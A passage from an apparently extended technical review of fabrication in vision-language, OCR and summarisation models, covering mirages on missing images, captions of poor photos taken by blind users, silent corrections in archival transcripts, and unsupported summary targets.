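| True images, some with unanswerable questions | 91.2% | 72.0% | 68.8% | 0.4% |

Further training on ordinary question-and-image pairs made mirages far more common. Training models to refuse when the image was blank did not teach them to refuse when it was the wrong image, and training them to refuse unanswerable questions about valid images helped in neither case. As in the trivia experiment by Kang, Wallace and colleagues, the training examples had to pair refusals with the kinds of input the model should refuse.

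The second stage seems to account for nearly all of the reduction in mirages. Used alone, it left a mirage rate of 6.1% across the three kinds of invalid image. Adding the first stage lowered that rate only to 6.0% and raised the share of valid images the model refused from 22.2% to 29.2%.

A filter based on SigLIP, a network similar to CLIP, reached the same mirage rate of 6.0% on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and refused 25.8% of true images. But the trained model answered more questions about true images correctly, 45.4% against 38.4% with the filter. Part of that advantage comes from extra training on this kind of question, since training on true images alone also raised accuracy. Instructing the original model to abstain when appropriate gave a mirage rate of 7.0%, but the model refused 38.0% of true images.

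Larger models need the training less but still benefit from it. In the Qwen2.5-VL family, the mirage rate before training was 45.0% at 7 billion parameters and 28.1% at 72 billion, and training reduced the larger model's rate to 10.1%. The 7-billion-parameter model also learned to decline in a situation it had not been trained on. As the researchers blurred true images, its refusal rate after the second stage alone rose from 22.2% to 74.8%.

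## Photographs taken by blind and low-vision people

Apps that describe images to blind and low-vision people routinely receive poor photographs, whereas models rarely receive blank or swapped pictures in ordinary use. The user photographs a tin, a medicine box or a room, and the app describes it and often takes follow-up questions. Be My AI and Microsoft's Seeing AI are made for this, and many people also use ChatGPT. Other services connect the user with a sighted person, such as a volunteer through Be My Eyes or a trained interpreter through Aira.

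Someone who can't see the screen has no easy way to check that a label faces the camera, is in the frame, is in focus and is the right way up. Some users also have physical disabilities that make it hard to hold a phone steady. Blur and bad framing make the input sparser by removing information. A rotated photo contains the same information as an upright one, but is probably rarer in training data.

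### What users report

*It's trained by non-disabled people* (Garg, Tang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 86 blind and low-vision adults in the United States who regularly use AI to describe images. About three quarters used it at least weekly to identify products. Roughly two thirds said they would mostly or always rely on AI alone to read a food label, and 45% said the same of medicine labels.

Two thirds of those who answered said taking a good photo was the hardest part, and most people needed two or three attempts. Only six of the 86 were very or extremely confident that they knew why a photo had failed.

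Respondents rated how often they met different errors, from 1 (never) to 6 (very frequently). Captions that left out critical information had the highest average, 3.8, and captions that were completely made up had the lowest, 2.7. This ranking probably understates fabrication, because a user who wants to know the flavour of a yogurt notices when the caption omits it, but nothing in the caption shows that a plausible flavour is wrong. More than half of the respondents rarely or never checked captions with a sighted person. One respondent's app had identified canned pears as canned peaches, in a household where someone is very allergic to peaches.

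### Four models on photos of household products

To measure accuracy directly, Garg and colleagues used photos from VizWiz, a collection of pictures taken by blind people. They kept only photos that at least three of five sighted crowdworkers could describe and in which the researchers could identify the product. Of these, 729 had no faults and 1,130 had at least one clear fault. A caption counted as correct only if it gave the product type, brand and variety, so "beans" was not enough for a can of Great Value light red kidney beans. Four researchers judged all 7,436 captions by hand.

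| Fault in the photo | Photos | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.2 90B | Molmo 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 729 | 98.5% | 95.7% | 86.1% | 86.8% |
| Any fault | 1,130 | 74.9% | 71.7% | 44.1% | 36.1% |
| Blur only | 143 | 78.3% | 79.0% | 49.7% | 51.7% |
| Framing only | 250 | 83.6% | 76.4% | 55.6% | 49.6% |
| Rotation only | 55 | 89.1% | 87.3% | 70.9% | 34.5% |
| Blur and framing | 242 | 71.1% | 67.8% | 36.4% | 35.5% |
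| Blur and rotation | 75 | 57.3% | 66.7% | 36.0% | 18.7% |
| Framing and rotation | 146 | 77.4% | 70.5% | 47.3% | 28.1% |
| All three | 132 | 63.6% | 65.2% | 27.3% | 15.9% |

The first row suggests that the models can recognize most of these products, so unfamiliarity can't explain the fall. Rotation best shows how much the fall depends on the model, since it removes nothing from the picture. On rotated photos, GPT-4.1's score fell by about nine percentage points and Molmo's by 52, although only 55 photos had rotation as their sole fault. Software could turn a photo upright before captioning it, but Garg and colleagues gave the models the photos as they were.

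Combined faults reduced caption accuracy less than their separate effects would predict. In the regression for GPT-4.1, the odds of a correct caption are about 61 to 1 for a photo with no faults, 3.8 to 1 for one that is only blurred, and 5 to 1 for one that is only badly framed. If the two effects multiplied, photos with both faults would get a correct caption only 24% of the time, but the actual figure was 71%. Garg and colleagues think that once a photo is bad enough, further damage matters little, but the selection of photos may be a better explanation. Sighted crowdworkers would also have failed on photos with two severe faults, so the photos that remained probably had milder ones.

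The table also compares photos of different products, so a pair of nearly identical photos of Mucinex, a cough medicine, comes closer to a controlled test. Both are blurred and rotated by 90 degrees, but the first cuts off half of the "M". No model wrote a fully correct caption for the first photo, while three of the four did for the second.

### Wrong names and admissions of doubt

A caption can be scored as incorrect without containing anything invented. For the first Mucinex photo, GPT-4.1 and Gemini named the medicine correctly but left out "maximum strength". Llama and Molmo copied the brand as "Aucinex", a fair reading of the photo. Captions scored as correct can also include false details. For the second photo, GPT-4.1 wrote that the box held 14 tablets and Gemini wrote 10, and both captions were scored as correct.

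Other captions named the wrong product with no sign of doubt. One photo of a 12-pack of Sprite Zero showed the word "zero" but not "Sprite". Gemini, Llama and Molmo called it Pepsi, and GPT-4.1 called it Dr Pepper. Gemini described a blurred can of kidney beans as Dole sliced strawberries in syrup and included wording for the label. Llama described the same can as tomato soup, and Molmo described it as turkey chili.

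The same gap-filling can also give the right answer. When a photo cut off most of a packet of Tide Pods, GPT-4.1 and Gemini still identified it from the fragments "Tid" and "DS", which fit few products. Many products fit "zero" on blue cardboard, and in that case the models seem to have chosen a familiar one.

The four models gave the brand of a carton of Dawn orange juice as "Dalin", "Dairymen", "Dair" and "Dewon". These errors seem to range from misreading to fabrication. Three look like attempts to copy unclear letters, while "Dairymen" looks more like a word filled in because it suits a carton.

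A few captions were tentative. In one photo, the logo on a can of Manwich sloppy joe sauce was mostly out of view. GPT-4.1's caption described "what appears to be a tomato-based product" whose brand was not fully visible, while Gemini's identified the can as Campbell's tomato soup. Both count as errors, but a user could tell from GPT-4.1's caption that turning the can might help.

The instructions discouraged the models from expressing doubt by asking for the brand and variety and telling them not to mention blur or a partly visible object. The study therefore can't show how often the models would express doubt otherwise, and the instructions may have caused some of the confident wrong names. Garg and colleagues also did not count how many of the incorrect captions omitted, misread or invented something.

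### Questions that the photo does not answer

In an earlier study, *Long-Form Answers to Visual Questions from Blind and Low Vision People*, Huh, Xu and colleagues (2024) measured how often models declined to answer. They collected 4,200 answers to 600 questions that blind people had asked about their photos. The answers came from six models and from 20 people with experience of describing images. Crowdworkers had marked 230 of the questions as unanswerable, often because the photo was blurred or did not show the object.

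Huh and colleagues then told the models to judge whether each question was answerable and to abstain if it was not. They counted an answer as abstaining if any sentence in it expressed an inability to answer, even if another sentence offered a guess. The last two columns, which show false abstention, are calculated from their published rates.

| Source of answers | Unanswerable, declined by default | Unanswerable, declined when instructed | Answerable, declined by default | Answerable, declined when instructed |
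|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human describers | 57% | | 16% | |
| GPT-4V | 82% | 88% | 25% | 36% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 42% | 84% | 11% | 29% |
| BLIP-2 | 16% | 73% | 8% | 31% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 14% | 51% | 2% | 17% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 14% | 74% | 2% | 20% |
| InstructBLIP | 10% | 72% | 4% | 40% |

The instruction helped most with models that had rarely declined to answer. With it, LLaVA declined 60 percentage points more of the unanswerable questions but did 18 points worse on the answerable ones. GPT-4V already declined more readily, and it lost more on the answerable questions than it gained on the unanswerable ones.

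Answering an "unanswerable" question is not always fabrication. The human describers answered 99 of the 230, often ones that a minority of the crowdworkers had also answered. Huh and colleagues report that models often invented visual details for these questions, but the researchers did not check every statement, so the exact rate is unknown.

When asked for the expiry date on a packet of non-dairy cheese in a blurred photo, Gemini answered "06 05 2023", while GPT-4V said that the photo was too blurry and asked for a better one. The photo comes from a collection published in 2018, so the date is almost certainly invented. It fits the period in which Google trained Gemini better than it fits a packet photographed in 2018 or earlier.

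Blind and low-vision users may not notice when an answer is wrong. Twenty of them rated answers from Gemini, GPT-4V and the human describers as highly plausible, with an average score of 0.84 out of 1, but sighted people who could see the photos rated Gemini's answers as significantly less correct than the others. In interviews, the blind and low-vision participants said that detail made them trust an answer more. GPT-4V and the describers often expressed uncertainty about poor photos, which reduced that trust, so a model that expresses uncertainty can seem less reliable than one that invents a date.

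Wrong answers also outnumbered refusals in *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (2026), a more recent diary study of blind and low-vision people's everyday use of an app called VisionPal. The app answered 57% of their 549 answerable questions correctly and 22% incorrectly or mostly incorrectly, and it abstained on 11%. The researchers found that the app abstained inconsistently, and that both the wording of the request and the composition of the photo seemed to matter. The wrong answers included misreadings and reasoning mistakes as well as fabrications.

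### Are models worse than people on poor photos?

Garg and colleagues included only photos that people could identify, which puts human accuracy near 100% by construction. This excluded any photos that a model could identify but no person could. Their result, with GPT-4.1 falling from 98.5% to 74.9%, shows that models miss a good deal of what sighted people can see, but not whether people or models would do better on an unselected set of bad photos.

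Chen (2026), in *Telling Is Not Seeing*, compared models and people on the same blurred images. Four people with normal vision had named the objects in greyscale photos at eight levels of blur, with 16 kinds of object in all. Chen gave 14 models 160 photos at each level and divided each model's loss of accuracy by the human loss:

$$R = \frac{\text{model's loss of accuracy}}{\text{people's loss of accuracy}}$$

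An $R$ of 1 means that blur causes the same loss for the model as for people. For seven models, including Gemini-3.8-Flash, Claude-Opus-5.5 and GPT-6-Sol, the 90% confidence interval for $R$ lay between 0.80 and 1.25, which Chen counts as equal to people's loss. No model tolerated more blur than people did.

This test put people at a disadvantage by showing them each photo for only a fifth of a second, whereas a volunteer helping a blind caller can study a colour photo for as long as necessary. Naming one of 16 kinds of object is also much easier than finding a brand and flavour in small print. The newest models may therefore still be worse than an unhurried person at reading a blurred label.

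People and models can also lose the same amount of accuracy but fabricate to different degrees. At the strongest blur, people did no better than chance, so they must have been guessing too. Outside a test, a person would probably say that the picture was too blurred. Chen's accuracy scores do not show whether a model would do the same.

*Seeing without Looking* (2026) shows that models can fail in different ways when they lose the same information. The researchers asked models whether particular objects were in an image, with and without added noise. At the heavier of two noise levels, LLaVA missed 47% of the objects that were there, up from 8%, but it said "yes" to absent objects only slightly more often (6%, up from 4%). Gemma 3 declined to answer 78% of the questions and said "yes" to all the others, although about 40% of those objects were absent.

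### Newer models and easy pictures

No one seems to have repeated the product test with models from late 2026. Other tests suggest that perception is still a weak point, even with pictures that people find easy.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple questions, such as how many of the mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The top five models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, and visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers across the test. Extra reasoning helped much less with visual questions than with text. That makes sense if the model failed to extract the relevant detail from the image, since thinking longer about the wrong detail won't correct it. The 73% includes misperceptions such as a miscounted mug, so it is not a fabrication rate. The researchers built the test from questions that had already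 caused at least one model to fail, so it does not show how common such errors are in ordinary use.

Reading text in pictures matters more for identifying products. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of human visual abilities, the best model scored 45.3% on recognising text. Before the researchers added GPT-6-Astra, all eight models had failed 37.2% of the text items in all three runs. These results are consistent with earlier models' trouble reading flavours and varieties in small print but, like the earlier findings, they don't show whether a model invented the text or misread it.

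The most direct evidence of fabrication in newer models comes from *MissingBench-Verified* (2026), which removed an essential part of an object from a picture and asked ten leading models about it. The models recognised these parts well in the original pictures, but often reported them as still visible after the edit. This resembles filling in the missing half of a label, but a badly framed photo doesn't show what lies outside it, so a model can reasonably infer that a bottle has a cap. The edited picture shows the place where the part should be, so the model's answer contradicts what is visible.

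### Retakes, cautious prompts and better training photos

The simplest remedy is to ask for another photo, and the two pictures of Mucinex show how much a small movement of the camera can help. However, *Beyond Visual Perception* (2025), an interview study with Be My AI users, found that the app could report that a picture was blurry or cut off but couldn't explain how to adjust the camera.

Respondents to the survey by Garg and colleagues reported the same frustration. Of the 47 people who commented on Be My AI's feedback, 26 were positive and 21 had mixed or negative views. Seeing AI beeps while the user moves a product or its barcode into view, and only 14 of the 41 people who commented on this feature were wholly positive. One respondent, writing about people blind since birth, said that "how to deal with photos completely escapes us". Several people wanted guidance on framing and lighting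 before they took the photo. Neither study tested whether such guidance would reduce fabrication.

A prompt that encourages abstention needs no new photo, but Huh and colleagues found that it also makes models refuse questions they could have answered. Garg and colleagues suggest, but did not test, partial abstention, in which the caption keeps the details the model is confident about and drops the rest. For the first Mucinex photo, that would mean giving the brand and saying the strength was not legible.

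They also recommend training on photos like those blind people take, perhaps made by blurring, cropping and rotating good photos in steps, and then testing the model on real ones. This is also untested here, and its success would depend on how it is done. Molmo's training already included overlapping crops of each image, yet bad framing alone cut its accuracy by 37 percentage points.

The target captions would need as much care as the photos. If a developer crops "Sprite" out of a picture but keeps "Sprite Zero" as the correct caption, the model can lower its loss only by guessing the brand, much as Whisper learned to invent speaker names from transcripts that contained them. A safer target would be "a blue 12-pack of a zero-sugar drink, with the brand out of view."

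## Reading damaged, unusual or misspelt text

Reading a product label in a photo is an example of optical character recognition (OCR), which turns a picture of text into characters that a computer can search and copy. Archives use OCR on scanned files, and companies use it on invoices and forms. Older OCR programs label shapes as characters. Many organisations are now replacing them with vision-language models, which write out the text of a page much as they write a caption.

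### Labelling shapes and writing text

A traditional OCR program finds the lines of text on a page and assigns a character or a blank to each narrow slice of each line. Tesseract, docTR and Kraken all work roughly like this. Their networks take neighbouring slices into account, so they can learn some spelling patterns, but they don't use the text they have already produced. This gives them a weak prior, like that of the Conformer-CTC speech recogniser that returned nothing for most clips of city noise. If a faint "e" looks like a "c", the output may be "thc", and a reader can see that something went wrong.

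A vision-language model uses the text so far, as well as the image, to predict the next word. In the middle of an English sentence, "thc" is so unlikely that the model writes "the", which is almost always right. The same tendency can turn a faint, rare surname into a common one, with no sign of the change in the output.

In practice, both vision-language models and older OCR programs sometimes misread a word as another real word, but vision-language models do so more often. Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026), in *Reading or Guessing?*, compared five vision-language models with Tesseract and Kraken on printed books in Ancient Greek and Arabic. When the vision-language models got the letters of an Arabic word wrong, they produced another real word 44.5% of the time, compared with 34.3% for Tesseract and 21.9% for Kraken. In Greek, the figures were 27.2%, 21.2% and 17.1%. Most of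 the vision-language models' misreadings were therefore still non-words, which a spelling checker could flag.

### The Uruguayan dictatorship archive

Fluent errors are especially harmful in documents that serve as evidence. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (Gardella, Mariño and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 OCR systems on 175 pages from an archive of over three million. The pages are mostly typed reports by government agencies during Uruguay's military dictatorship of 1973 to 1985. Historians and human rights investigators use such archives to reconstruct state violence and identify victims. The scans come from microfilm and are pure black and white, with heavy noise.

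The researchers call an error a hallucination if the text is plausible but has no direct support in the image, or contradicts it. Mistaking a damaged "e" for a "c" doesn't count. However, they never counted hallucinations under this definition. The study offers examples of fabrication but no rate. What they did measure was the character error rate:

| System | Type | Median page | Mean of all pages |
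|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6, with reasoning | General vision-language model | 1.7% | 11.2% |
| Surya-OCR | Vision-language model for OCR | 4.0% | 8.9% |
| docTR | Traditional | 5.7% | 10.2% |
| Tesseract | Traditional | 11.9% | 20.9% |

Qwen 3.6 made the fewest errors on a typical page, but its mean error was higher than docTR's. On a few pages, vision-language models skipped large parts of the text or got stuck repeating themselves, often when they reached a long row of dots. Most of the medians, but not the means, support Gardella and colleagues' conclusion that these models consistently outperform traditional programs.

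Skipped text and loops at least raise the error rate. A changed name or date hardly affects it. Suppose a page of 2,000 characters and 320 words reports that Juan Pérez was arrested in 1975, and a model copies it perfectly except that it writes "José Pérez" and "1976". The first names differ in three letters and the years in one digit. Compare this with a program that reads "e" as "c" in 40 different words:

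| Transcript | Wrong characters | Character error rate | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong first name and year | 4 | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| "e" read as "c" 40 times | 40 | 2.0% | 12.5% |

The first transcript scores far better on both measures, but it misidentifies the person being accused or commemorated. Most readers could correct the second transcript's errors without seeing the original. Gardella and colleagues recommend marking the names, dates and identifiers in each correct transcript and scoring them separately.

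Their examples include a patch of the page with no readable text. The prompt told the models to write "[ilegible]" in such places and not to invent anything, yet most wrote plausible words. Different models wrote different words, which suggests that they came from each model's prior. Surya often read unclear Spanish words as English ones, as one would expect of a model trained mostly on English.

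Other examples fit this explanation less well. Models added names to a list that was easy to read, and replaced people and countries with others. In most of these substitutions, the original text was clearly legible. The models may extract less from harsh microfilm type than a person does, but the study doesn't test this. Because the researchers selected the examples by hand, the examples don't show how common such substitutions are.

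### Counting silent corrections

Some of the errors in the Uruguayan transcripts were corrections of the typist's spelling. Qwen 3.6 corrected "avejas" but left "permamentes" unchanged. An archive that wants a faithful copy would count the correction as a mistake, and a reader of the transcript can't tell which words the model has changed.

*Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (Lee, Ak and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test that counts such corrections. The researchers altered about 5% of the characters in 1,455 pages of web text in English, Chinese and Korean. In some versions they scrambled the letters of some words ("standard" became "sdanartd"), and in others they replaced letters with similar-looking or random ones. They then produced a crisp image of each altered page, so the altered words were atypical but legible. A system got full marks only for copying the text exactly, errors included.

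The table shows how many percentage points the alterations added to the word error rate in English. The last column shows how many of the errors on scrambled words were restorations of the original word.

| System | Scrambled letters | Similar-looking letters | Errors that restored the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| docTR | +0.12 | +0.45 | 0% |
| Tesseract | +0.17 | +0.72 | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +0.13 | +0.23 | 0% |
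| MinerU2.5-Pro | +0.61 | +0.84 | 16% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | +1.94 | +1.98 | 24% |
| olmOCR-2-7B | +3.42 | +2.48 | 59% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | +6.90 | +6.77 | 46% |

The figures in the last column are not shares of all altered words, although the paper describes them that way. olmOCR-2 got only 4.8% of the scrambled words wrong, so it silently corrected about 3% of all scrambled words. GPT-5.4-mini silently corrected about 0.8%.

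Lee and colleagues argue that systems with stronger language priors rewrite more. Gemini 3 Flash does not fit this pattern easily, since it is a general-purpose model yet rewrote nothing (though its English result covers only 456 of the 500 pages). The damage from scrambling also did not grow steadily with model size. In the Qwen3.5 family, scrambling added 1.80 points at 0.8 billion parameters and 1.44 at 27 billion. As with speech recognisers built on large language models, a strong prior does little harm if the model also extracts strong evidence from the input.

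In a second experiment, the researchers highlighted one word on each of 500 pages and asked Qwen3-VL-4B to read it. The model restored the original word for 4.9% of scrambled words and 6.0% of words with similar-looking letters, but for none of the random strings. This fits Bayes' rule, because a random string isn't close to any particular word. The model restored scrambled words of four to six letters most often, at 8% to 10%, and restored none of the words with eight or more letters.

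They also compared the model's internal signals for each altered word with those for the original. Of the 20 restored words in this comparison, 19 were in the quarter of altered words whose last-layer signals had changed least. They interpret this small change as the condition that triggers rewriting. But the last layer largely determines the output, so similar signals there should produce the same word. The model's attention to a scrambled word was also usually higher than its attention to the original. This finding is more informative because it suggests that the model didn't simply fail to detect the change.

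The most surprising claim is that altering some words also makes the model misread others on the page. Qwen3-VL-4B's error rate on untouched words rose from 0.40% to 2.93% when other words were scrambled. However, the model supposedly got only 4% of the scrambled words wrong on full pages, which is difficult to reconcile with the highlighting experiment, where it failed to copy 31% of scrambled words exactly. At a 31% failure rate, the scrambled words alone would have added over two points to the word error rate on full pages, most of the 3.3 points observed. Some of the errors attributed to untouched words may therefore belong to scrambled ones.

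Telling a model to copy typos exactly and correct nothing reduced the damage caused by scrambling from 2.04 to 1.07 points for Qwen3-VL-4B and from 1.48 to 1.04 points for Qwen3.5-4B. The instruction is free to use, but it raised errors on unaltered pages from 0.29% to 0.66% for Qwen3-VL-4B and from 0.25% to 0.34% for Qwen3.5-4B. It is therefore more useful for a collection full of misspellings than for clean modern print.

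### Ancient Greek and Arabic

Karamolegkou and colleagues ran a similar test in languages that models see less often. When they reordered whole words, the character error rate hardly changed, because each word still looked normal. When they shuffled the letters of every sentence across its words, the error rates of all five vision-language models rose, by 12.6 to 42.5 percentage points in Greek and by 10.6 to 26.2 in Arabic. The error rates of the two traditional programs rose by 2.5 to 6.1 points.

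Specialised training can't explain this difference, because Tesseract also stayed closer to the displayed text than any vision-language model, and unlike Kraken, it was not trained on the kind of books used in the test. The results don't prove that the models were correcting the text. They may just misread unfamiliar letter sequences, and the researchers did not count how often a model turned nonsense back into the original word.

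On real scans of Greek pages, Kraken and the vision-language model LightOnOCR-1B had the same median character error rate, 4.1%, but Kraken's errors were concentrated in fewer lines. Kraken copied 53% of lines perfectly, compared with 27% for LightOnOCR, so an editor would have fewer lines to correct.

### Did the wrong word come from the page?

To trace where a wrong word came from, the researchers fed a model's own transcription back to it and calculated each piece's support score, with the page image as the input. They call this score image gain.

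They then compared minor errors, where the letters were right but an accent or similar mark was wrong, with whole-word errors, where the model wrote a different word. If whole-word errors came from the prior, they should have a lower image gain. The table shows the median gain for each kind.

| Model | Greek, minor | Greek, whole word | Arabic, minor | Arabic, whole word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| olmOCR-2-7B | 1.40 | 0.17 | 4.44 | 3.53 |
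| Qwen3-VL-2B | 1.88 | 2.04 | 2.31 | 1.48 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 1.30 | 1.97 | 3.46 | 2.50 |

In Greek, olmOCR's whole-word errors look like guesses. Their gain of 0.17 means, assuming natural logarithms, that the image made a typical piece of a wrong word only about 1.2 times as likely. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the image made such pieces about seven times as likely, so the model seems to have misread the page rather than ignored it. The differences for these two models remained when the researchers compared errors within the same page, but the difference for Qwen3-VL-2B did not. In Arabic, all three models had lower gains for whole-word errors.

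The same wrong word in two transcripts can therefore have different causes, and a remedy that works for one may not work for the other. This may partly explain why changes to decoding had such inconsistent effects. The table shows how four of these changes affected the median character error rate, in percentage points. Negative numbers are improvements.

| Change | Greek, Qwen 2B | Greek, Qwen 8B | Arabic, Qwen 2B | Arabic, Qwen 8B |
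|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast with no image | −1.06 | −1.73 | +7.76 | +2.91 |
| Contrast with a noisy image (VCD) | +0.25 | +0.13 | −2.95 | −0.50 |
| Only characters of the right script | +74.7 | +62.1 | +0.09 | +0.11 |
| Correction by a language model that can't see the page | −0.28 | −0.02 | +0.87 | +2.38 |

The first two rows are contrastive methods that had mixed results on image captions. Favero and colleagues' method, which contrasts the model's predictions with those it makes without the image, helped in Greek but made results worse in Arabic. VCD, from Leng and colleagues, helped in Arabic, but its small effects in Greek could be due to chance.

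The two tests differed in text length as well as language. The Greek inputs were whole pages and the Arabic ones single lines, so length could also have reversed the effect. Vocabulary partly explains the results of the script restriction. Qwen 2B has 4,197 vocabulary entries that fit the Arabic restriction but only 769 that fit the Greek one, which leaves it few to choose from when writing Greek.

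### Signs and labels that spell nothing

Text on signs, vehicles and machinery often contains codes, fragments and other strings that aren't words. In *When Semantics Mislead Vision*, Liu, Shu and colleagues (2025) edited photographs of signs so that "MOTEL" read "MMOTEL" and "PULL" read "PULLa". The models they tested still gave the original words.

They also built TextHalu-Bench, a set of 1,730 questions about text in photographs that emphasizes isolated numbers, incomplete words and rare strings. People scored 96.8 out of 100, GPT-4o 45.3, and Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a much smaller model, 48.3. These scores don't measure fabrication alone, because many of the photos also have poor contrast, odd fonts or partly hidden text, and a model loses points for any misreading.

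Their remedy draws on the fact that a model's layers can disagree about what a sign reads. Layers that paid more attention to the area around the text tended to give the correct answer a higher probability relative to the wrong one. The method estimates from the model's attention where the text is, then finds the layer $\ell^*$ that attends to it most. It mixes a little of that layer's signal into the last layer's, just before the model chooses a word:

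$$\hat{h} = 0.9\,h_{\text{last}} + 0.1\,h_{\ell^*}$$

This raised Qwen2.5-VL-3B's score from 48.3 to 53.8 with no further training, though generation took about a third longer. LLaVA-NeXT, which is worse at reading text, gained only 0.6 points. A model can't recover a sign's wording from an earlier layer if none of its layers has extracted it. Training on about 10,000 images with edited text instead gained only about one point.

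### Rewarding a model for leaving gaps

The tests by Lee and by Liu mostly involve text that a person could read. On a damaged document, some characters are gone, and a correct transcription leaves them out. In *Seeing is Believing?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) created such cases by blurring or covering fields on identity cards, receipts, invoices and prescriptions. Their benchmark, KIE-HVQA, has 400 test examples. A model should copy every recognisable character, even if it is partly hidden, and leave a space for those that nobody could read.

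They trained a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL in two stages. It first learned from worked examples that reasoned about which characters were visible. Then came reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to the same question and training makes the ones with above-average rewards more likely. The reward compares the model's answer with the correct one:

$$\text{similarity} = 1 - \frac{\text{number of single-character edits}}{\text{length of the longer text}}$$

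It takes a weighted sum of this similarity for the clear characters, the unclear characters and the final answer. In one example, something covers the "t" and "i" in "Beautiful", so the correct answer is "Beau ful". A final answer of "Beautiful" needs two edits in nine characters and gets a similarity of 0.78, while one that leaves the gap gets 1. With ordinary training targets, the guess would have counted as fully correct. The guess is harmless here because only one common word fits, but several doses could fit a gap on a prescription.

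The trained model scored 58.1 out of 100, about 28 points more than GPT-4o (30.2). Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the other models, scored 35.0. The published comparison includes no newer models, so it doesn't show how current ones would do. Most of the improvement came from training on the worked examples, which alone brought the score to 52.2. Preparing the examples took about 12 hours, training on them took about four, and the reinforcement learning that followed took several hours. Scores on ordinary OCR tests hardly changed.

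The 28-point gap probably exaggerates the difference in fabrication. GPT-4o scored only 22.8 on the *clear* characters, although it was not far behind the trained model on ordinary OCR tests. It can presumably read those characters, so it may have lost many points for not answering in the required format, which the trained model had practised. It is also unclear how much the trained model improved, because the table gives identical scores for the smallest and largest versions of the original Qwen2.5-VL, most likely by mistake.

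### Deciding when to withhold an answer

Yao, Kulshrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, tried to detect models' mistakes without changing the models. They had two open models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Gemma3-12B, answer questions about text in images and videos, then trained probes to predict from the models' internal signals whether each answer was correct. In the best design, they trained one probe per layer, selected the five most accurate, and withheld the answer if most of those five predicted a mistake.

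On OCRBench v2, a broad collection of text-reading questions, the published figures imply that Qwen answered about 44% correctly. The probes withheld about 59% of its answers. Of the rest, 78% were correct, but so were about a fifth of the withheld answers. They respond to any kind of mistake, so these results don't show how many fabrications the probes caught.

The researchers report a 7.6% improvement in abstention accuracy, the share of cases in which the system rightly answered or abstained, but the gains in their table appear smaller. Across four collections, the probes averaged 75.0% for Qwen, compared with 72.2% for the best alternative, and 72.7% for Gemma, compared with 71.4%.

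The probes add little computation because they use signals that the model produces anyway. However, they need labelled examples of right and wrong answers, and access to internal signals that commercial services usually don't provide. Their average accuracy also fell to between 54% and 67% when the researchers trained them on one collection and tested them on others. A method that generates five answers and checks whether they agree scored between 63% and 74% in the same comparison. It needs no trained classifier, but generating the extra answers takes more computation.

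### Whose documents?

None of these six studies compares fabrication across groups of people. The Uruguayan archive contains handwritten notes, but Gardella and colleagues give no separate results for them, and the identity cards that He and colleagues created show fictional people. We therefore can't estimate from these studies whether models fabricate more text for people with unusual names or poorly scanned documents.

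Some of the studies report accuracy by language. On clean pages in the test by Lee and colleagues, Tesseract got 0.3% of words wrong in English but 40.1% in Korean, and docTR supports neither Korean nor Chinese. On the Arabic books, Tesseract had a median character error rate of 24.6%, against 10.5% for the best vision-language model and 3.1% for Kraken, which was trained on similar books. An archive without a recogniser trained on its own kind of material may therefore have to choose between one that visibly garbles much of the page and one that makes fewer errors that are harder to notice.

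## Summaries of short, noisy or incomplete sources

A summariser usually gets clean text, so its input is rarely as empty as a silent recording or a black photograph. But even a long, detailed source can lack something people expect in the summary, such as names, places and dates in a news summary, or allergies and examination findings in a doctor's note. The source then provides good evidence for most of the summary but none for the missing detail, and a check for blank input won't catch the problem.

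### Targets that contain more than the article

XSum is a collection of 226,711 BBC news articles for training and testing summarisers. The introductory sentence of each article is the target summary, and the rest is the source. Journalists assume readers have read the introductory sentence before the rest, so a full name or a date may appear only in that sentence. A model trained on these pairs can reproduce such details only by guessing, as early versions of Whisper did with speakers' names.

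Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, measured how often summaries of 500 articles contained unsupported content. Three annotators read each article with five one-sentence summaries, four from models and one from the journalist, and marked any words that the article did not support. A summary counted as unfaithful if all three marked the same word. Between 73.1% and 79.3% of each model's summaries were unfaithful, as were 76.9% of the journalists' summaries.

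The models therefore added unsupported material about as often as their training targets did. The journalists, however, knew the facts, and Maynez and colleagues assumed without checking that their additions were true. Only 3% to 11% of the models' unfaithful summaries were judged true by all three annotators. Others may also have been true, since one dissenting annotator was enough to exclude a summary.

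One article described how Zac Goldsmith became the Conservative candidate for mayor of London. It did not give the year of the election, but one model correctly wrote "2016", as the journalist had. Another model wrote "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith". The leader of UKIP at the time was Nigel Farage, so "Nigel" was probably the name that most often followed "UKIP leader" in the training data.

These models are more than six years old, so their error rates are a poor guide to those of current models. The effect of the target summaries is more lasting in its relevance. *FEQA* (2020) reports that summarisers trained on news summaries that mostly copy the article's wording were much more faithful than those trained on XSum. Their errors were more often contradictions of the article, while the XSum-trained summarisers' errors were more often additions. The two collections also contain different articles,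 so the targets may not explain the whole difference.

### Labelling how much of a target is unsupported

If the targets teach a model to fabricate, one remedy is to delete the bad ones, but that can remove most of the training data. Filippova kept them all and labelled each with how much unsupported text it contained. The method works as follows:

1. Train two networks of the same design on the same targets. One sees the source and the other does not.
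2. Go through each target word by word. Flag a word if the network with the source predicted something else and also gave the actual word a lower probability than the network without the source did.
3. Divide the number of flagged words by the length of the target.
4. Sort the training pairs into five groups by this score, and put a tag for the group in front of each source.
5. Train the final model on the tagged pairs. When it writes new text, always give it the tag for the least unsupported group.

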